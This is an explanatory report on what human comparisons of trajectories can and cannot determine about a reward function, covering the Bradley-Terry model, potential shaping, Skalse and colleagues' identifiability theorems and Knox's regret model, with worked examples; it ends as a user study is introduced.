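# Identifiability of reward functions from human feedback on trajectories

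## Rewards, trajectories and the meaning of identifiability

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a computer program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function assigns a number to each thing the agent does. For most real tasks this function is hard to write by hand, so researchers often infer it from human feedback. A person judges which of two recorded stretches of behaviour is better, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the answers. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of feedback if an unlimited supply of that feedback would rule out all other candidates except those equivalent for the intended use.

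The technique is best known from chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method, in which developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences, fit a reward model to those preferences, and optimise the language model against the reward model. Developers now combine this with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The identifiability question has the same form for a chatbot's answers as for a robot's movements, but the calculations are easier for the robot.

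### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) define in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A state describes the agent's situation, and an action is something the agent can do there. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The process is called "Markov" because earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities any further. The definition also includes a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In learning from feedback, the setting is the same except that comparisons of trajectories replace the given reward function. The agent need not know the transition rule either, since it can learn by acting and observing what happens.

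A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one walk of a robot or one answer of a language model. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it:

G(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here τ is the trajectory, and s and a are the state and action at each step. When γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy achieves the highest expected return.

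Details vary between papers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people saw clips of one to two seconds, cut from longer recordings. Researchers call such a piece a segment or fragment, and its return is the sum of the rewards within it.

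If every state and action could have its own unrelated reward, there would be a great many numbers to learn. A common simplification is to assume that the reward depends only on a few features, meaning measurable properties of a state or action. The feature count of a trajectory, written Phi, is the vector that adds up the features along it. If w is a vector with one weight per feature, the return becomes

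G(τ) = w · Phi(τ),

that is, each feature's count times its weight, summed. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, make this assumption in their analysis, with the feature map known and the weights unknown, and note that it is widespread. The features may come from an engineer or from earlier training on unlabelled data. Learning the reward then means learning w.

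### Five walks

Suppose a robot crosses a park where every step lands on grass, gravel or water. The features are the three kinds of ground, so the feature count of a walk is the number of steps on each. The robot should follow the preferences of a person who likes grass a little, dislikes gravel a little and strongly dislikes water, which would ruin the robot. The true weights are (0.5, −0.5, −3), and there is no discount. The last column of the table shows the returns under an alternative reward function that differs only in giving water a weight of +3 instead of −3.

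| Walk | Grass | Gravel | Water | Return with water at −3 (true) | Return with water at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The two reward functions agree on every walk except D, the only one that touches water. An evaluator (the person giving the judgements) who sees only A, B, C and E would answer every question the same way under either function. Water is then an unseen state, meaning that it occurs in no trajectory on which anyone gave feedback.

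### From returns to judgements

To get from answers back to rewards, one needs an assumption about how an evaluator's answers depend on returns. The most common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. It gives the probability that the evaluator prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂ as

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(G(τ₁)) / [exp(G(τ₁)) + exp(G(τ₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)])).

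The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in returns. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving an estimate of how often one beats the other. For the robot, A's return is 2 higher than B's, so the evaluator picks A about 88% of the time. C and E have equal returns, so the evaluator picks each half the time. A's return is 3.5 higher than D's, so the evaluator picks A about 97% of the time.

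Given the probability, we can invert the formula to find the difference in returns. If p is the share of answers in favour of τ₁, the difference is ln(p / (1 − p)). The evaluator's occasional "mistakes" therefore carry information about the size of the gap. An 88% preference for A over B corresponds to a gap of 2, whereas a 60% preference would correspond to a gap of about 0.4. With features, the gap equals w · [Phi(τ₁) − Phi(τ₂)]. The vector in brackets, called the feature difference, is (2, −2, 0) for A and B. Because its last entry is zero, this comparison can never provide information about the weight on water.

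Many papers also multiply the returns by a coefficient β that represents how reliably the evaluator chooses the better option. The examples here take β = 1. As β grows, the evaluator makes fewer errors, and in the limit always picks the trajectory with the higher return. This noiseless judgement is called a hard preference. A hard preference for A over B implies only that G(A) is greater than G(B), not by how much, so the evaluator would have given the same answer if a step on grass were worth 500.

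### The feasible set

The feasible set contains all reward functions that are consistent with the feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes how hard preferences shape this set. Each comparison imposes an inequality. When the reward is linear in features, the inequality keeps the half-space of weights under which the chosen trajectory earns at least as much reward as the other. In the robot example, a preference for A over B keeps the weights under which grass is worth at least as much as gravel. These include the true weights, the weights with water at +3, and weights under which grass and gravel are both terrible but gravel is worse.

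The same paper has a small grid world that closely resembles the park. A robot must reach a goal in a room with a rug, and the reward has three features: going on the rug, getting the rug dirty, and reaching the goal. The evaluator compares a path over the rug with one around it and prefers the path around it. This rules out rewards under which going on the rug is good. It doesn't constrain the reward for reaching the goal, because both paths end there and the difference in that feature is zero. The difference in the water feature between A and B is also zero, because the water occurs in neither trajectory.

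When answers are noisy, "consistent" needs a more careful definition, because under the Bradley-Terry model every reward function gives any finite set of answers a nonzero probability. With unlimited answers, the feasible set consists of the reward functions that imply exactly the observed choice probabilities. Drago and colleagues call two models observationally equivalent when they produce the same distribution of answers. With finitely many answers, one can start from a prior distribution over reward functions and update it by Bayes' rule, as Jeon and colleagues do, so that reward functions that fit poorly gradually lose probability.

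### What counts as identified

A feasible set with many members need not be a problem. Skalse and colleagues treat both the feedback and the result of using the reward as functions of the reward. The feedback is good enough for a given use if any two reward functions that produce the same feedback also produce the same result. If the robot can only take walks A, B, C and E, it chooses A under both reward functions in the table, so the unknown sign of the water weight is harmless. If D is also available, the robot still chooses A under the true reward, with a return of 1, but under the rival it chooses D and ends up in the pond.

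*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls a model of preferences identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of answers generated by it is enough to infer a reward function that is behaviourally equivalent to the true one. In the paper's theorems, equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies, so the definition assumes that the reward will be used to find an optimal policy. The set must be exhaustive because, however many times the evaluator compares A, B, C and E, the answers leave out every pair that includes D. Comparing A with D would distinguish the two reward functions: about 97% of the answers would favour A if water is worth −3, and about 8% if it is worth +3. Whether a reward is identifiable therefore depends on which trajectories the evaluator is assumed to have judged.

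The claim also depends on which reward functions were candidates. An engineer who decides in advance that water counts as a kind of gravel has only two weights to learn, and the four dry walks then yield a definite figure for water, −0.5, but only because of that decision. According to Skalse and colleagues, a common response to ambiguity has been to add assumptions until the data single out one reward. They instead describe the ambiguity that remains under given assumptions.

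### Too little data and false assumptions

Identifiability concerns what unlimited feedback would determine. Two other sources of error are easy to confuse with a failure of identifiability, and one is a shortage of data. Suppose the evaluator compares A with B ten times. If nine answers favour A, the estimated gap in returns is ln 9, or about 2.2, close to the true value of 2. If eight do, the estimate drops to about 1.4, and if all ten do, it is infinite. Ten thousand answers would typically bring the estimate within a few hundredths of the true value. But even ten thousand comparisons of the dry walks would provide no information about the weight of water. Testing the learned reward on fresh comparisons of those walks would not expose the problem either, since the rewards with water at −3 and +3 predict every answer equally well.

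The other source of error is a false assumption, which statisticians call misspecification. Christiano and colleagues suspected that human raters make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the better option is, so they added to the Bradley-Terry formula a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Suppose the robot's evaluator behaves this way but an analyst uses the plain formula. The share of answers favouring A over B falls from 88% to about 84%, and the analyst infers a gap of about 1.7. The feedback still singles out one value for the gap, but that value is wrong, and more data will make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

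The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. More answers to the same questions help only with a shortage of data. Finding the missing weight for water requires a trajectory that enters water, or some other information about that weight, and correcting a false assumption requires a better model of the evaluator. Skalse and colleagues state that their results cover only the infinite-data limit and only feedback that arises in the assumed way, and they think it unlikely that such assumptions ever hold perfectly.

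### Where the question came from

The ambiguity of rewards first drew attention in work on demonstrations, where the learner watches an expert perform a task and tries to recover the reward the expert is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and identified the size of this set, which they called "degeneracy", as a key issue. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is then optimal. They proposed a heuristic that favours rewards under which the observed policy stands out most clearly from the alternatives. Learning from comparisons came later, and Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two independent papers of 2011, by Akrour and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made trajectory comparisons practical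 for large neural networks. Their system needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and learned new behaviours such as a backflip from about an hour of human time. They remarked in passing that the comparisons leave the position of the rewards underdetermined, and dealt with this by rescaling the learned rewards to have a mean of zero. In 2023, Skalse and colleagues found that no earlier work had formally characterised the ambiguity of trajectory comparisons, and set out to prove exactly which changes to a reward function can never be detected from such comparisons.

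## What unlimited comparisons determine when every transition has its own reward

Without features, each transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) has its own reward, and a judgement about one transition carries no information about the others. In a park divided into 100 squares, with four possible moves, the reward function has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 entries. Six theorems by Skalse and colleagues (3.7 to 3.12) concern what different kinds of feedback on trajectories determine about the reward in this setting. All six assume that the evaluator judges every relevant trajectory or pair of trajectories often enough to reveal the exact probability of each answer.

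The theorems cover whole trajectories and fragments. A whole trajectory begins in a start state and continues forever. An episode that ends also counts as a whole trajectory if its last state is a terminal state, where the agent remains and earns no reward. A fragment is finite and can begin in any state. The discount factor γ is always below 1 here.

### Potential shaping

Suppose the park has just three places: a gate where the robot starts, a lawn, and a shed where it stops for good. The discount factor is 0.5. The table below gives the true rewards, along with a second reward function obtained from them by potential shaping, a technique that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. To shape a reward function, one gives each state s a number h(s), called its potential, and sets

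r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

Most papers use Φ for the potential, but this report uses h to avoid confusion with the feature count Phi. A terminal state must have a potential of zero. Here the potentials are 4 for the gate, 6 for the lawn and 0 for the shed.

| Step | True reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate → lawn | 2 | 0.5 × 6 − 4 = −1 | 1 |
| gate → shed | 1 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −3 |
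| lawn → gate | −1 | 0.5 × 4 − 6 = −4 | −5 |
| lawn → shed | 4 | 0.5 × 0 − 6 = −6 | −2 |
| shed → shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two reward functions look very different. Going from the lawn to the shed is the best step under the true rewards, but it costs the robot 2 under the shaped ones. Now suppose the robot walks from the gate to the lawn, back to the gate and then to the shed. The changes along the way, with later ones discounted, add up to

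[0.5 h(lawn) − h(gate)] + 0.5 [0.5 h(gate) − h(lawn)] + 0.25 [0.5 h(shed) − h(gate)]
= (3 − 4) + (1 − 3) + (0 − 1) = −4.

The 3 that the robot gains on reaching the lawn cancels the 3 that it loses on leaving, and the same happens with the 1 for its return to the gate. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything between the two ends disappears. For a fragment of n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the general formula is

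G′ = G + γⁿ h(sₙ) − h(s₀).

On a trajectory that continues forever, γⁿ shrinks to zero, so the return falls by h(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force field, where the energy needed to travel between two points doesn't depend on the route.

The return of every walk from the gate therefore falls by 4. The direct walk to the shed goes from 1 to −3, the walk across the lawn from 4 to 0, and the walk with the detour from 1.75 to −2.25. The differences between returns stay the same, so the choice probabilities do too. Under either reward function, an evaluator who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers the walk across the lawn to the direct walk about 95% of the time.

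This works because all the walks start at the gate. If the robot sometimes starts on the lawn, the evaluator can compare a walk from the lawn straight to the shed with a walk from the gate over the lawn to the shed. Both have a true return of 4, so the evaluator should pick each half the time. Under the shaped rewards their returns are −2 and 0, so the evaluator should pick the walk from the gate about 88% of the time. Shaping is therefore undetectable only if the potential has the same value in every start state. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves more generally that if two distributions of trajectories differ in their start-state distributions, some potential reverses the preference between them.

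In an environment without terminal states, adding a constant c to every reward is also potential shaping. The potential is −c/(1 − γ) in every state, and the return of every whole trajectory rises by c/(1 − γ). Comparisons of whole trajectories therefore can't determine which rewards are positive and which are negative there.

The shaping formula contains h(s′), so a shaped reward may vary with the state in which a step ends. Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity can shrink if the reward depends only on the current state and action. This restriction makes no difference when each action has a single outcome, as in the table. But suppose a robot that sets out from the gate for the lawn sometimes slips and ends up in the shed. Both outcomes must then have the same reward, so the lawn and the shed must have the same potential. The shed's potential is zero, so the lawn's must be zero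 too.

### Unreachable transitions

Some rewards have no effect on the feedback. Most of the 40,000 entries for the park with 100 squares describe jumps between squares that aren't neighbours. If each move has a single outcome, only 400 transitions are possible. The other 39,600 never occur in a recording, so their rewards could be anything. Skalse and colleagues use the term "mask" for a change that sets the rewards of certain transitions freely and leaves the rest unchanged.

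If the evaluator sees only whole trajectories, their comparisons leave more rewards undetermined. Suppose the park has an island with its own paths but no bridge. A robot could walk those paths if someone put it there, but no trajectory from the gate includes them, so these transitions are possible but unreachable. The evaluator would give the same answers whether they loved or hated the island. Fragments can begin anywhere, so comparisons of fragments do reveal the rewards on the island.

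No policy can collect the unknown rewards on the island, so they are harmless unless the environment changes, for example because someone builds a bridge to the island.

The robot in the earlier example could walk into the pond, but nobody had judged a walk that did. The theorems rule out such gaps by assuming that the evaluator judges every possible trajectory. In a real data set, if a reachable transition occurs in no judged trajectory, its reward is as unconstrained as that of an impossible transition, because without features there is nothing else to infer it from.

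### The six theorems

The next table summarises the results. "Shaping" means potential shaping, with the stated condition on the start states.

| Theorem | Feedback | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential in start states; unreachable transitions |
| 3.8 | Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Impossible transitions |
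| 3.9 | Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all start states; unreachable transitions |
| 3.10 | Hard preferences over fragments of any length | Scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, everything except the order and signs of the rewards |
| 3.11 | Hard preferences over whole trajectories | At least scale, shaping with equal potential in all start states, and unreachable transitions |
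| 3.12 | Hard preferences over lotteries of whole trajectories | Scale, shaping with equal potential in all start states, and unreachable transitions |

Theorem 3.7 concerns an evaluator who reports the exact return of every whole trajectory. We have seen that such reports can't reveal a potential that is zero in the start states. Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse, that the reports determine everything else except the rewards of unreachable transitions. Suppose two reward functions give every whole trajectory the same return, and fix one route from the gate to some reachable state, such as the lawn. The two functions may give this route different returns, but they give the same total however the robot continues. Their returns for the continuation must therefore differ by the same amount whichever continuation the robot takes, and this amount is the potential of the lawn.

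The same reasoning works if all the totals differ by a constant, as they do in the three-place park. Going straight from the lawn to the shed gives a return of 4 under the true rewards and −2 under the shaped ones. Going by way of the gate gives −0.5 and −6.5. Both gaps are 6, the potential of the lawn in the example. A step's reward equals the return from its first state minus the discounted return from the next, so the potentials account for the whole difference between the two reward functions.

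Noisy comparisons provide almost as much information as exact reports of returns. From the choice probabilities, the analyst can work out how far every trajectory's return lies above or below that of a reference trajectory. Only the reference trajectory's own return remains unknown. This is why Theorem 3.9 allows the potential in the start states to be any constant, while Theorem 3.7 requires it to be zero. In the example, an exact report would reveal whether the direct walk to the shed is worth 1 or −3, but comparisons with other walks from the gate would not.

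This ambiguity is harmless for training a robot in the same park, because every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. Two learned reward functions can therefore assign different rewards to every reachable step and still be equivalent. Jenner and colleagues give a rule for choosing one representative from each family of reward functions that differ only by shaping, which makes such functions easier to compare.

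### Comparing a step with an empty fragment

Theorem 3.8 allows comparisons between fragments of any length, including length zero. An empty fragment consists of one state and no steps, so its return is 0. If the evaluator compares it with a single step from the same state, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(step preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β r(s, a, s′))),

where β is the evaluator's reliability coefficient. The analyst can solve this for the reward:

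r(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

With β = 1, an evaluator should prefer the step from the lawn to the shed over the empty fragment about 98% of the time if the step is worth 4, but only about 12% of the time if it is worth −2, so this one comparison distinguishes the true rewards from the shaped ones. More generally, shaping adds γ h(s′) − h(s) to the return of a single step but leaves the return of the empty fragment at zero. It therefore changes at least one such comparison unless the added amount is zero for every possible transition. The comparisons determine all the rewards that matter, leaving only those of impossible transitions undetermined.

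The calculation assumes that the analyst knows β. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers feedback from several experts with different values of β and shows that their answers depend only on β times the difference in returns. An expert with β = 1 who values a step at 4 behaves exactly like one with β = 2 who values it at 2. If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards is also undetermined, in both Theorem 3.8 and Theorem 3.9. A positive rescaling doesn't change which policy is best. But if β could also be negative, meaning that the expert tends to pick the worse option, the sign of the rewards would be undetermined too.

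It is less clear how to put the question to a person. One could ask whether it would be better for the robot to take the step or for nothing to happen, but people may well think about where the step leads. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model in which the evaluator adds to a fragment's return an estimate V of the reward still to come from its last state. The empty fragment is then worth V(s), and the step is worth r(s, a, s′) + V(s′). The difference is

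r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) − V(s),

which is the true reward with potential shaping, without a discount. An analyst who applied the formula from Theorem 3.8 to this person's answers would learn a shaped reward and mistake it for the true one. Theorem 3.8 therefore relies heavily on the assumed model of choice, and in practice evaluators often compare segments of equal length, which rules out the comparison with an empty fragment altogether.

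### Why noisy choices reveal more than hard preferences

With unlimited data, an evaluator whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model is more informative than one who never makes mistakes. Error-free choices (hard preferences) give only the order of the returns, which is ordinal information, whereas the frequencies of noisy choices also give the sizes of the gaps between returns, which is cardinal information.

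For example, at the gate the robot can take a safe route worth 1 or try a shortcut over a footbridge. The shortcut is worth 3 if the footbridge is open, which happens half the time, and nothing otherwise. The robot's later steps earn nothing in any of these cases. The shortcut has an expected return of 1.5, so the robot should take it. If crossing an open footbridge were worth only 1.2, the shortcut's expected return would be 0.6, and the robot should take the safe route.

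Hard preferences can't show whether crossing an open footbridge is worth 3 or 1.2, because in both cases the evaluator prefers the crossing to the safe route, and the safe route to finding the footbridge closed. With noisy choices, the evaluator picks the crossing over the safe route about 88% of the time if the crossing is worth 3, and about 55% of the time if it is worth 1.2. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons of fragments are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but that hard preferences over fragments sometimes are not. Hard preferences can be insufficient when actions have uncertain outcomes, because the robot then has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss.

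Theorem 3.10 bounds the ambiguity that hard preferences over fragments leave in the reward function. The scale is always undetermined, since multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change any preference. But comparisons with the empty fragment determine whether each possible step has a positive, negative or zero reward, and comparisons between single steps determine the order of their rewards. Skalse and colleagues call a change to the rewards that preserves these signs and this order a zero-preserving monotonic transformation.

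How many of these transformations go undetected depends on the environment, and the proof includes an example at each extreme. One example has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns as much as taking the second once, which fixes the ratio between the two rewards and leaves only their scale undetermined. In the other example, the agent earns a positive reward on its first step and nothing afterwards, so hard preferences determine only that the first reward is positive.

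The advantage of noisy choices depends on the noise having a particular form. Skalse and colleagues stress this, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about the Bradley-Terry model before outlining a way to learn from noiseless preferences. If an evaluator picked the worse trajectory 10% of the time, whether the other was ahead by 0.2 or by 2, the answers would reveal only the order of the trajectories.

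Even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, large gaps are hard to measure. With β = 1, the evaluator picks the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons when the gap is 10, and about once in 160,000 when it is 12. A data set of ordinary size would contain no mistakes in either case, so the analyst would in effect have hard preferences.

### Lotteries over trajectories

Hard preferences can reveal sizes if the evaluator compares lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories). Theorem 3.12 assumes that the evaluator always prefers the lottery with the higher expected return. To measure the value of crossing the footbridge, one could offer the evaluator a choice between the safe route for certain and a lottery that gives the crossing with probability p and the closed footbridge otherwise. The evaluator is indifferent at p = 1/3 if the crossing is worth 3, and at p = 5/6 if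 it is worth 1.2.

This approach comes from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. In their theory, preferences over lotteries determine the utility of each outcome up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies all utilities by a positive number and adds a constant. Skalse and colleagues apply this result to rewards by treating the return as the utility. Multiplying the returns corresponds to rescaling the rewards, and adding a constant corresponds to potential shaping with the same potential in every start state. The rewards of unreachable transitions can again take any value.

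*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reaches a slightly stronger conclusion from different assumptions. If a person's preferences satisfy five axioms, they determine a reward function up to a positive scale factor, which rules out shaping. The preferences in that paper include finite histories, and we have already seen that comparing fragments can reveal a potential that can't be identified from whole trajectories.

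### Hard preferences over whole trajectories

Skalse and colleagues have only a partial result for hard preferences over whole trajectories without lotteries. Their Theorem 3.11 lists changes to the reward that never affect the answers: positive rescaling, shaping with equal potential in all start states, and changes to unreachable transitions. They note that the list is incomplete for at least some environments, and they leave the exact characterisation as an open problem. The footbridge is one such environment, since lowering the value of the crossing from 3 to 1.2 isn't on the list but preserves the order of all the robot's trajectories.

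Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, later solved a version of the problem with more feedback. They assume that the discount factor is at least 0.5 and that the comparisons cover every infinite sequence of states and actions, including those that could never occur in the environment. Under these assumptions, two reward functions that rank all the sequences the same way have returns that are positive affine transformations of each other, so hard preferences are as informative as preferences over lotteries.

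This is because delay can weight rewards the way probability does. Suppose the robot can take steps worth 3, 1 and 0 in any order, with a discount factor of 0.5. Taking the middle step forever gives a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Alternating between the worst and best steps, starting with the worst, gives 3 × (0.5 + 0.125 + …) = 2, so the evaluator is indifferent between the two. If the best step were worth only 1.2, alternating would give 0.8 and the evaluator would prefer the middle step.

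The proof shows that a suitable mixture of two steps always exists when γ is at least 0.5. For any number between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), some subset of the discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on then adds up to that number. If γ is 0.25, no subset has a sum between one third and 1, because the sum is at least 1 with the first weight and at most one third without it. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem itself fails for values below 0.5, but they note that researchers nearly always use higher ones.

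To turn this into a statement about rewards, we can use the result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that affine changes in the return correspond exactly to potential shaping and positive rescaling of the reward. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, a sequence can begin in any state, so the potential must be the same everywhere. So the rewards are determined except for their scale and a constant added to all of them.

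Marklund and Van Roy prove a similar result for hard preferences over fragments. They consider all finite sequences of states and actions, without discounting. In their model, the person judges each fragment by imagining how it would continue. They also assume that some reward function represents the person's preferences over lotteries of infinite trajectories. If a reward function, combined with some estimate of future reward, fits the preferences over fragments, then that reward function also ranks the lotteries correctly. This holds even if the person's expectations about the future are wrong.

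Both results include comparisons of sequences that the environment may not allow. If the evaluator sees only possible trajectories, the conclusion of Skalse and Abate's theorem can fail. Their example is a tree-shaped environment in which the agent earns nothing after reaching the end of a branch. The footbridge problem has this form. Each branch can have its own return, so the returns can change in many ways while keeping their order.

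Skalse and Abate consider the ranking of all sequences more relevant, partly because a reward function that agrees with the true one only on the possible trajectories may lead to different behaviour in another environment. But evaluators who watch recordings of a real robot see only what the robot can do. For them, the original question is only partly answered, and Skalse and Abate leave a fuller study of restricted sets of trajectories to future work. If the robot can repeat and recombine its steps, evaluators may encounter ties and near-ties that determine the ratios between rewards, but if every walk ends after a single choice, there may be none.

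## How the assumed model of human choice changes the answer

A preference between two trajectories constrains the reward function only if we assume a model of how people choose. The theorems in the previous section mostly assume that evaluators compare returns. If evaluators compare something else, the same preferences imply different reward functions, and unlimited feedback may narrow down the reward function more or less than it would if they compared returns.

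### Partial return and regret

The assumption used so far, that people compare the sums of the rewards within two fragments, is called the partial-return model. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each fragment departs from the best possible behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s if the robot acts optimally from then on, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. Without discounting, the regret of a fragment is

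regret(τ) = [V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀, a₀)] + [V\*(s₁) − Q\*(s₁, a₁)] + …

Each bracket is the loss from one action, and it is zero if the action was optimal. The regret model puts regret into the logistic formula in place of the return:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁)])).

Suppose a robot has to reach a shed and gets a reward of −1 for every step. An evaluator compares two fragments, one showing two steps towards the shed and the other showing two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so under the partial-return model the evaluator picks each half the time. The steps towards the shed have no regret. Each step away has a regret of 2, because the robot gets −1 for that step and another −1 for the step needed to undo it. The fragment that moves away has a total regret of 4, so under the regret model the evaluator picks the fragment that approaches the shed about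 98% of the time.

If every action has a certain outcome, most of the terms in the sum cancel, leaving

regret(τ) = V\*(s₀) − [G(τ) + V\*(sₙ)].

The evaluator then considers both the rewards in the fragment and how good its first and last states are. If two such fragments start in the same state and both end in a terminal state, the value of the first state is the same for both and the value of the last is zero, so the two models make the same predictions. The choice between them therefore matters less for chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most feedback on language models concerns single-step decisions, for which the differences between these models largely disappear.

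### What partial return leaves open

Under the partial return model of human choice, Knox and colleagues find several ways that comparisons of fragments with one fixed length can fail to determine which policies are optimal.

The first case involves hard preferences and chance, and its example is similar to the footbridge. Suppose a gamble has even odds of losing 10 or winning some amount. Winning 11 would make it worth taking, and winning 9 would not, but the evaluator gives the same answers either way.

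Hard preferences can also fail to identify the best policy in a deterministic environment. Suppose the robot can reach the shed in one step through thorns, with a reward of −3, or in two steps along a path. The path is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1, but the thorns are better if each path step has a reward of −2. An evaluator who compares single steps prefers a path step to the thorns in both cases, so these comparisons can't determine which route is better.

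We could tell these two cases apart if the evaluator's choices were noisy, since the evaluator would pick the path step 88% of the time in the first and 73% in the second. But even noisy choices can't reveal a constant added to the reward of every step. Adding c to every step raises the return of every n-step fragment by nc, so the difference between two such fragments stays the same. A discount factor changes the size of the increase, but it is still equal for both fragments. The table shows how such a constant affects the robot's best route.

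| Constant added | Thorns (one step) | Each path step | Whole path (two steps) | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1 | −2 | take the path |
| −2 | −5 | −3 | −6 | go through the thorns |
| +2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | walk back and forth on the path forever |

A thorn step and a path step differ by 2 in every row, so the evaluator's answers are the same. The constant is harmless if every episode has the same number of steps, because every policy then gains or loses the same amount. When episodes can end early, a positive constant rewards the robot for prolonging the episode, and a negative one rewards it for finishing sooner. Knox and colleagues report that without a stopgap for this problem, learning with the partial-return model performed catastrophically badly in grid worlds with episodes that could end. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers often force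 every episode to have the same length.

The last gap is the discount factor, which describes how much the evaluator cares about future rewards. Comparisons of one-step fragments cannot identify it because these fragments contain no later rewards to discount.

None of this contradicts the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. Their theorem assumes that the discount factor is known and that the data include comparisons between fragments of different lengths, such as one step and two, or one step and the empty fragment. These comparisons reveal the constant, but the data won't contain them if an engineer cuts all recordings to the same length.

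### What regret determines

Knox and colleagues prove that, under the regret model, comparisons of fixed-length fragments always determine the set of optimal policies. The lowest possible regret is zero, and only fragments made up entirely of optimal actions achieve it. With unlimited answers, the analyst can rank all the fragments. The actions in the top group are the optimal actions in each state, and they define the optimal policies.

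The proof needs only the ranking of fragments by regret, so it works for both noisy and hard preferences. The evaluator must pick the fragment with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly on ties, but the probabilities need not follow the logistic formula. The discount factor can be unknown. In the footbridge example, an evaluator who judges by regret assesses the decision to take the shortcut, regardless of whether the bridge was open. If the crossing is worth 3, the safe route has a regret of 0.5 and the shortcut has none, so the evaluator prefers the shortcut. If the crossing is worth 1.2, the shortcut has a regret of 0.4 and the safe route has none, so the evaluator's hard preference reverses. The analyst can therefore learn which route the robot should take.

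The assumptions are still strong. Every pair of fragments of the chosen length must appear infinitely often, the analyst must search all reward functions, and the evaluator must rank fragments by their true regret. Even then, the feedback does not fully determine the reward. Potential shaping, for example, changes the reward but not the regret, and two rewards with the same optimal policies in one park may have different optimal policies in another.

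A mistake about which model people follow can be hard to notice. The 2023 paper *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when people answer according to regret but the analyst assumes partial return. The two formulas have the same form, so the analyst mistakes each step's optimal advantage, which is minus its regret, for its reward. This can still lead to good behaviour in the original environment, since optimal steps score 0 and all others score less. But if a fallen tree later blocks the best path, steps towards the tree still score 0.

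### How people actually chose

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Ordinary road cost $1 per step and brick road $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each subject drove the van and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of fragments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

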